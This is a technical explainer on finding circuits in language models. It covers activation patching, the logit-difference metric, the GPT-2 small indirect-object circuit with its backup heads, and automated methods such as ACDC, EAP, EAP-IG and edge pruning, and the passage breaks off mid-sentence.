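# Finding Circuits in Language Models, With and Without a Chosen Target Behaviour

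## What a circuit is and how interventions reveal it

A circuit is a part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal computations. Engineers don't directly choose what a network learns, and training leaves them with a huge table of unlabelled numbers. A researcher who reports a circuit claims that a small part of the network accounts for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and that switching off the rest would leave that behaviour mostly intact.

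Researchers were already extracting simple state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but the current idea of a circuit comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, by following the weights from neuron to neuron. They found, for example, that detectors for wheels and windows fed a detector for cars. They proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that such chains of neurons form algorithms a person can read from the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Most interpretability work still focused on individual neurons or features until 2022, according to Yao and Prakash's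 course notes *Circuit Discovery* (2024). That year, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues) traced one behaviour from input to output in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards. Researchers have used this example as a test case ever since.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. It is not quite the same as a mechanism, which is the computation the model uses to produce its output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because what a search returns depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the connections and measures success, so two different circuits may describe the same mechanism.

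### A transformer as a graph

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it maintains a vector called the residual stream, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds its output to it.

The additions come from two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight each position should give to each earlier one, then copies a transformed version of what it finds there. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what the vector already holds. If $a_k$ stands for the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$ and $m_k$ for the output of its MLP, the residual stream after layer $L$ is

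$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding. (This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which analysts usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Almost all circuit analysis depends on that sum. Each component adds its output to the total without overwriting it, so a head in layer 9 can still read the output of a head in layer 2 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Different components can use different directions in it, so they need not interfere with each other.

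Every component therefore has a possible connection, or edge, to every later one. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads and one MLP each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the final output to get a graph of 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges partly because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A head in the last layer can receive from the token input and from the thirteen components in each of the eleven earlier layers. Each of these 144 sources connects to all three inputs, which gives the head 432 incoming edges.

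The graph is one possible description of the model. A researcher could also give each neuron or each token position its own node, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The running code adds up all the earlier outputs and passes the total to the next layer, rather than sending them through 32,000 separate connections. The analyst separates the total into its parts afterwards.

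### Mary, John and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as a competent reader would. They chose this task partly because it has an obvious procedure: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A transformer's output alone does not show whether it follows that procedure.

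Finding out which components matter requires a measure of how well the model is doing. At the last position, the model turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The measure here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model prefers the right name. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

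Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 generated sentences of this type, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave an apple to". The logit difference ignores those other words. It also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John.

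### Swapping activations between runs

Suppose a researcher finds that the output of an attention head carries information about which name occurs twice. This does not show that the model uses the information, because later parts of the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the head's output and see whether the model's output changes.

The standard way to do so is activation patching. An activation is the value that a part of the model outputs during a run, and patching replaces it with its value from a different run. The procedure needs a second prompt, a contrast prompt, which resembles the first but lacks the information under study. For the running example one can change a single word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The length and grammar stay the same, and the right answer is now "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best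 Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the method as three runs:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the contrast prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", the component carries something that matters for the choice. Patching from the clean run into the contrast run is called denoising. In noising, the researcher instead runs the clean prompt, inserts one activation from the contrast run and checks whether the right answer becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the model needs that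 component to maintain it.

Some invented figures for one attention head, call it A, show how the two can come apart.

| Run | Prompt | Source of head A's output | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gave | Clean run | +4 |
| Contrast | Mary gave | Contrast run | −4 |
| Denoising | Mary gave | Clean run | +2 |
| Noising | John gave | Contrast run | +3 |

The gap between the clean and the contrast run is 8. Zhang and Nanda divide the change that a patch brings about by this gap, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For denoising this gives

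$$\frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75.$$

The same division for noising gives a loss of $(4 - 3)/8 = 0.125$. Head A alone can restore three quarters of the behaviour, but the model loses only an eighth when A's contribution is wrong. The two numbers would be equal if the contributions of all components simply added up. The difference suggests an interaction, probably redundancy, where another head can supply the same information as A.

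Heimersheim and Nanda describe such cases as logic gates. When either of two components is enough (an OR gate), noising one changes nothing because the other still works, whereas denoising finds both. When the behaviour requires both components (an AND gate), noising finds both, whereas denoising either one alone changes nothing. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. With random words as the contrast prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word encodings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

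The example also shows how easy it is to read too much into a denoising result. Patching the neuron is sufficient only because its stored activation already contains the results of the computation before it. A patch late in the network can therefore restore the behaviour completely but reveal very little about how the model produced it.

OR gates also occur in real models. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup components, which take over a function only when a researcher removes the component that usually performs it. Backups usually replace only part of the lost contribution. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, they replaced about 70% of it, so noising the original component still has an effect, but one much smaller than the component's actual contribution.

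Patching in either direction only measures the effect of differences between the two prompts. A head that represents "a name should come next" has much the same activation whether John or Mary gives the apple, so swapping it does almost nothing, even though the model could hardly do the task without it. Ablation is a blunter method that doesn't need a matched prompt for each sentence. The researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average over many texts. This removes more information than patching, but it can also push the model into states that no real text would produce. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and preferred averages.

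The patches described so far replace a component's output for every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed for the indirect-object task, tests a single edge by replacing that output for only one later component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a case where component A affects the model's output only through component B from one where A affects it directly and B merely amplifies the signal.

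### Why heads and neurons are imperfect units

All of this assumes that a component can be sensibly interpreted on its own, which is often not the case. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

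Attention heads have the same problem to a lesser degree. An induction head, for instance, attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue repeated text. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead signalled that a name had occurred twice. Someone who labelled these heads by their usual function would have misunderstood their role in this task.

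One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to correspond to one interpretable property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a small network given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

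Storing features this way makes them interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the two features further away. The network's non-linear step sets the negative values to zero. The remaining interference is tolerable as long as two features are seldom active at once. A network with many dimensions can represent many more features than dimensions with little interference, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

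Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, although the term is common in the literature. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough capacity, and the methods that extract readable features can find them even without superposition. Whatever the cause, if one neuron has several unrelated functions, a circuit made of neurons or heads will fail to separate them. Much recent work therefore replaces these components with learned features, which a second network extracts from the model's activations.

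### Two questions to bring to a model

An analyst may want to know how a model produces a behaviour they have already chosen, such as picking Mary over John. Or they may start with a model and some text, with no particular behaviour in mind, and want to know what the model is doing with that text.

Most circuit research starts with a chosen target behaviour. Barez and colleagues divide this research into studies of a capability, defined by a dataset of similar prompts, and studies of the model's response to one particular prompt. In both, the researcher decides what to explain. Even a single-prompt study usually begins from a specific output token and traces back what produced it.

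Activation patching fits that situation well, because the analyst must know what they are looking for to write the contrast prompt and choose the two tokens for the logit difference. Someone who suspects that a model is doing something odd, but cannot say what, has no basis for choosing the prompt or the tokens.

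## Why most methods need a chosen target, and how to choose one

To measure a causal effect, an analyst has to choose what the effect is on. Replacing one activation in GPT-2 small shifts the logits of all of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and most of those shifts have nothing to do with Mary or John. An analyst who patches each of the model's roughly 32,000 edges in turn gets 32,000 lists of 50,000 changes. They have to decide how to turn each list into a single number before they can rank the edges.

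The choice of metric can change which edges seem important. Suppose edge P raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each, while edge Q raises "Mary" by 1 and lowers "John" by 1. Measured by the logit of "Mary" alone, P has twice the effect of Q. Measured by the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits, P has no effect and Q has an effect of 2.

Write $F$ for the chosen number, which is the target. The patching score of an edge $e$ is then

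$$\Delta_e = F(\text{run with } e \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{unaltered run}).$$

The patched run exists whether or not anyone has chosen $F$, but the score does not.

Patching needs a separate run for every edge, so many methods estimate the score from a gradient instead. This doesn't remove the need for a target. Conmy and colleagues write the estimated importance of a component $C$ as

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\bigl(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\,\right|,$$

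where $x_i$ is a prompt, $x_i'$ is its contrast prompt and $C(x)$ is the component's output. The bracket holds the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and the gradient gives the rate at which $F$ responds to that output. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every component at once, but only because $F$ is a single number. With all the logits in its place, each component would have some 50,000 gradients, and the analyst would again have nothing to rank.

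The formula also includes the other things the analyst must supply, which are the prompts and the values that replace the original activations. A method is target-conditioned if its result depends on a target the analyst chose beforehand.

### The behaviour and its prompts

Conmy and colleagues describe a routine that several circuit studies share. Researchers notice a behaviour, write a dataset of prompts that elicits it, pick a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model before they start patching. One example is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with "18" or a higher number. Conmy and colleagues recommend choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one tends to produce a mixture of circuits that is hard to interpret. The model also has to perform the task reliably, or there is little to explain.

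As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a task here is defined only by its dataset. "Indirect object identification" is a researcher's name for a set of sentences, and the search uses only those sentences. Their wording can strongly affect the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using several sentence templates. The resulting circuits fell into two groups, overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the indirect-object sentences altered the circuits that one gradient-based method returned. A claim about a whole task therefore needs prompts that vary in the ways the task allows, though different circuits may still implement the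 same mechanism.

The published tasks are also unrepresentative of what models do. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers chose them because they were simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The success of circuit discovery on the Mary and John task is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a behaviour that is harder to define.

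### The contrast prompt

A contrast prompt determines which information a patch can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several contrasts for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An Italian version of the prompt picks out the parts of the model that represent the language, while "The Louvre is in" picks out those that process the landmark. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

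An experiment by Zhang and Nanda shows that the same thing happens inside the indirect-object circuit. The circuit, which Wang and colleagues found, works roughly in stages. Early heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this on to the last position, where they steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

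Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head on 500 such sentences, using two kinds of contrast. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table lists the heads they detected with the logit difference as the target, and shows both contrasts applied to the running example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The numbers are the layer and head, both counted from zero.

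| Contrast prompt | Heads that help the right answer | Heads that work against it |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, John gave an apple to | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Changing the second subject finds one induction head (5.5), three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and only one of the three name movers. Changing the first two names finds all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Both experiments use the same model and clean prompts, but an analyst who ran only one would miss heads that the other finds.

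The names in the prompts may explain why. In the contrast that begins with Mary and John, both names are available to copy, and the runs differ in which one the model should avoid. Restoring a single S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, whereas restoring a name mover recovers only that head's contribution. In the contrast with Alice and Bob, "Mary" does not appear, so redirecting the name movers cannot recover it. Only a patch that carries the name, such as a name mover's stored output, can do so.

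Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because they narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit. But a larger difference between the prompts is not necessarily better. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and changed the contrast set. For toxic text, it replaced the matched contrasts with unrelated web text. Only 7% of the edges in either circuit were in both, yet steering the model with the two circuits had similar effects. For sycophancy, which the study tested with multiple-choice questions, the search failed when the contrasts lacked that format, because it could no longer separate what was specific to sycophancy from what was specific to multiple choice.

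The circuit sometimes depends less on the choice of contrast. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for the circuit that ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, uses to recognise repeated segments. Different contrasts recovered a shared core and mostly affected how many components the circuit needed. An analyst can't know in advance how much the contrast will matter, so it is worth running at least two before naming a circuit.

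### The output quantity

The logit difference is a natural target because each component's contribution adds to it almost linearly. However, it rises when the logit for "John" falls as well as when the logit for "Mary" rises. In the invented figures of the previous section, the difference was +4 in the clean run and −4 in the contrast run. A patch that only scrambled the model until both names had the same logit would move the difference from −4 to 0 and score 0.5. That score would suggest the patch had restored half the behaviour, although it had supplied no information about who gets the apple. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

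Probabilities change less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second subject, the average probability of the original right name was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed to count as detected, but the head was detected when they used the logit difference.

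A probability difference is still useful when there are many right answers. For example, "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has 82 right completions, from "18" to "99". The usual target is the total probability of the right numbers minus the total probability of the wrong ones. These totals have a clear meaning, unlike a sum of 82 logits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions. If $P$ is the full model's output and $Q$ the output of a candidate circuit, it is

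$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The analyst names no right or wrong answer, so it can look as if KL divergence had removed the need for a target. It removes the chosen token, but the chosen prompts remain. With sentences about Mary and John, and contrasts that change only the names, most of what a patch can disturb concerns names. The dataset still selects the behaviour, even though the formula never mentions it.

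The drawback is less specificity. The right name gets only about half the probability in these sentences, so the rest of the weight in the sum goes to other words. A component may be included in the circuit because it affects one of those words.

Conmy and colleagues compared targets by checking how well ACDC, their automated search, recovered circuits that people had found by hand. They scored recovery by the area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On indirect objects, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. The gap was wider on the greater-than task, at 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the logit difference. But a gradient-based method they also tested on indirect objects scored higher with the logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect references,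 so these scores measure agreement with earlier researchers' findings, which may be wrong.

ACDC has trouble partly because a search can push the logit difference too high. Some of the circuits it produced had a difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. They performed the task more strongly than the model does, partly because dropping the negative heads raises the score that the search maximises. KL divergence penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as for falling short. Even so, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at settings that also included many other heads.

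Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, while Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence. These recommendations are compatible because they fit different uses. The logit difference suits an analyst examining components one at a time to learn what they do for a particular answer. KL divergence is safer when an algorithm removes thousands of edges, since the algorithm can otherwise produce a circuit that scores well but doesn't behave like the model. Computing several metrics takes little extra compute, because most of the compute goes into running the model.

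The target can be a quantity inside the model rather than an output. An analyst who already knows about the name movers can measure how strongly one of them attends to "Mary", and search for the components that control that attention.

### The replacement values

The analyst also has to choose whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or the activation from a contrast prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Zeroing also removes what the component contributes on every prompt, such as a constant that later layers rely on. An average preserves that constant, but the analyst must then choose which texts to average over. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

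These choices define different effects, so a circuit that works under one may fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) inserted activations from contrast prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation, then tested those circuits using average activations instead. Circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

No replacement value works best for every model. ACDC's score on indirect objects under KL divergence fell from 0.869 to 0.539, close to guessing, when it used zeros instead of contrast activations. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, zeros gave perfect recovery, while contrast activations scored 0.679 and 0.200. Contrast activations are usually the better default for language models because they come from real text, but any reported circuit should include the replacement rule used to find it. Replacement values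 can also distort the scores used to test a finished circuit.

### What a chosen target leaves out

A circuit found this way explains one quantity on one set of prompts. Suppose GPT-2 small continued the running example with "his friend Mary". The meaning would be much the same, but the next token would be "his", and the difference between "Mary" and "John" at that position would not explain why the model chose "his". Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, raise the general problem that a mechanism found for one chosen completion may not apply to a paraphrase, and that answers with the same meaning may come from different internal computations.

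A broader target helps only up to a point. An analyst could add up the probabilities of every phrasing they can think of, but the measurement would miss any others. This matters most in an audit for behaviour that nobody expected.

Even methods meant to let the data decide require the analyst to make choices. Cho and colleagues call their approach unsupervised, but it begins with a prompt from the analyst. The model then generates hundreds of continuations, and the method groups them by meaning and by the internal features that contributed to them. It still computes gradients of a number, the logit of each generated token minus the average logit. The analyst also picks the model that measures meaning, how much weight meaning gets, and a setting that controls how finely to divide the continuations.

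The table compares the main methods, including several that later sections explain, by who makes each choice. A transcoder, which appears in three rows, is an auxiliary network trained to imitate an MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Method | Units | Inputs | Output quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching by hand | Analyst: heads, MLP layers or neurons | Analyst: prompts and contrasts | Analyst: often a logit difference |
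| ACDC | Analyst | Analyst: prompts and contrasts | Analyst: KL divergence or a task metric |
| Edge attribution patching (gradient estimates for edges) | Analyst | Analyst: prompts and contrasts | Analyst: often a logit difference |
| Data-driven circuit discovery (Rai and colleagues) | Analyst | Analyst: prompts and contrasts, which an algorithm then groups | Analyst: logit difference |
| Attribution graphs | Training objective, usually a transcoder's | Analyst: one prompt | Analyst: chosen output tokens |
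| Grouping text by shared features | Training objective of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder | Analyst: a body of text | The text: its actual next tokens |
| Grouping sampled continuations (Cho and colleagues) | Training objective of a transcoder | Analyst: one prompt | Sampler: the tokens it generates |
| Weight decomposition | Training objective | Analyst: a body of text | Training objective: agreement with the original model's output |

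The objection is right that every row involves a choice by the analyst, but the choices differ in how much the analyst must already know. To pick the logits of "Mary" and "John", the analyst needs an expectation about what the model will write. An analyst who picks only a prompt or a body of text doesn't need one, and can still discover a behaviour they had not thought of. In this sense, the methods in the last three rows can fairly be called unsupervised.

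Choosing targets by sampling the model's answers can miss rare ones. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 independent samples. Cho and colleagues also use nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most likely candidates, so some rare answers may never appear, even with more samples.

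## Searching for the circuit behind a chosen behaviour

Once an analyst has chosen prompts, a contrast and a target, they still have to find the few parts of the model that matter to the behaviour. This is difficult mainly because a large model has too many edges to patch one by one, and because patching single parts can miss heads that compensate for one another.

### The indirect-object circuit

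Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. They first used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits. For the patching, they used contrast sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original names. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued back to the early layers. At each stage they examined what the new heads attend to and what they add to the residual stream. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table shows what each group does with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

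| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
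| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

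The S-inhibition heads send two signals: which name occurred twice, and where its first occurrence is. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is the same for the name signal, or 0 if that signal points to an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. When they reversed only the position, the model came to prefer "John".

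If this account is right, the model should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

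The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not investigate in detail. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all the layers after the first together destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

### How backup heads mislead a search

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed anything. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although this should have removed most of the answer. A second round of path patching showed that other heads were now supplying the name. The researchers kept the eight heads with the largest effects. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

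The negative name movers also changed, with both opposing the right answer less and head 10.7 beginning to support it. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, had trained the model to work with parts missing, but they did not test this. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

Suppose a primary head contributes 3 to the logit difference. Its backup contributes nothing while the primary works, but contributes 2.5 once the primary is removed.

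| Intervention | Logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| Remove the primary | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove the backup | 3.0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 3.0 |
| Remove the primary, hold the backup at its normal output | 0 | 3.0 |

The two heads' separate effects add up to 0.5, but their joint effect is 3, which accounts for the whole behaviour. A search that discards every head with an effect below 1 would discard both.

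As the last two rows show, removing the heads together or keeping the backup from responding reveals the primary's real contribution. Denoising would also reveal it. Restoring the primary in the contrast run would recover the full 3, but restoring the backup would recover nothing, because its stored activation comes from a clean run in which it was inactive.

### ACDC removes one edge at a time

The first automated methods date from 2023 and 2024. Their published results come mostly from GPT-2 small and are now mainly of historical interest, but current methods still use the same ideas. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, automates the backward search:

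1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Take the node closest to the output and go through its incoming edges.
3. Replace one edge's activation with its value from the contrast prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
4. If this makes the output diverge from the full model's by less than an additional $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat.

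If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

Removing an edge is a narrower intervention than removing a head, so it may not activate a backup. If ACDC cuts only the edge from the primary to the output, the backup still receives the primary's normal signal through another edge and stays idle. The measured effect is then the full 3, so ACDC keeps the edge. Cutting the backup's edge to the output has no effect, so ACDC drops it. The resulting circuit describes the intact model well but does not show that the behaviour would survive the loss of the primary.

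ACDC's decisions also depend on the order in which it visits the edges. When two edges carry the same information, cutting the first changes little, so ACDC drops it and then keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one experiment. Another weakness is that the circuit can change a lot with the threshold, and there is no obvious way to choose the threshold.

The largest obstacle is the amount of computation required, because ACDC runs the model on the whole set of prompts for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Counted the same way, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.6 million. Each run also takes roughly 65 times as much computation, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters. Testing every edge would therefore take about 3,000 times as much computation as it does for GPT-2 small.

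### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids those separate runs by applying to edges the gradient estimate described earlier for components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give its score for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$\bigl(z'_u - z_u\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ is its output on the contrast prompt. $L$ is a loss, usually the chosen metric with its sign reversed. $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$'s input, so a head gets a separate score for each component that receives its output.

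For each pair of prompts, the method runs the model forwards on both and backwards once on the clean one, which scores all 32,491 edges at once. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that edges that work against the right answer can also be included.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. This assumption fails when a component is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input hardly affect its output. Suppose a signal $x$ contributes $4\sigma(x)$ to the logit difference, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Let $x$ be 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the contrast prompt. Replacing the clean value with the contrast value lowers the logit difference from almost 4 to almost 0, a drop of 3.98. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, so EAP predicts a drop of only 0.12.

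EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, adds a technique called integrated gradients. It measures the gradient at several points between the contrast prompt and the clean prompt and takes the average:

$$\bigl(z'_u-z_u\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right).$$

In the bracket, $z$ and $z'$ are the numerical encodings of the two prompts, and the method blends these encodings in different proportions. If $x$ moves evenly from −6 to 6 in the example above, five steps give an estimated drop of 3.94, close to the true value. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps, which takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP. The number of runs still does not grow with the number of edges, though each run takes more computation in a larger model.

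EAP cannot use KL divergence from the full model as its loss, because the unpatched model's output on the clean prompt is identical to the full model's, which makes the gradient zero. Blending the prompts also solves this problem, because the gradient on a blended prompt is usually not zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. The gap was especially wide for subject–verb agreement. EAP scored the edge from the token input to the first MLP layer too low, although the behaviour needs that edge. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, and removing these heads emptied the circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this failure, and its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's on all six tasks. On the indirect-object task, however, with the logit difference as the target, both methods' circuits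 were clearly worse than circuits built from exact patching scores.

EAP-IG did better than EAP on roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. But its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's, and its total error was not consistently smaller. Both methods score each edge separately, so neither can measure the combined effect of two redundant parts.

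### Learning what to keep

Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, evaluates the edges jointly. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and sets the input of component $v$ to

$$\sum_{u}\bigl[m_{uv}\,z_u+(1-m_{uv})\,z'_u\bigr].$$

A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone, and a mask of 0 replaces its signal with the one from the contrast prompt. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the masks. In simplified form, it minimises

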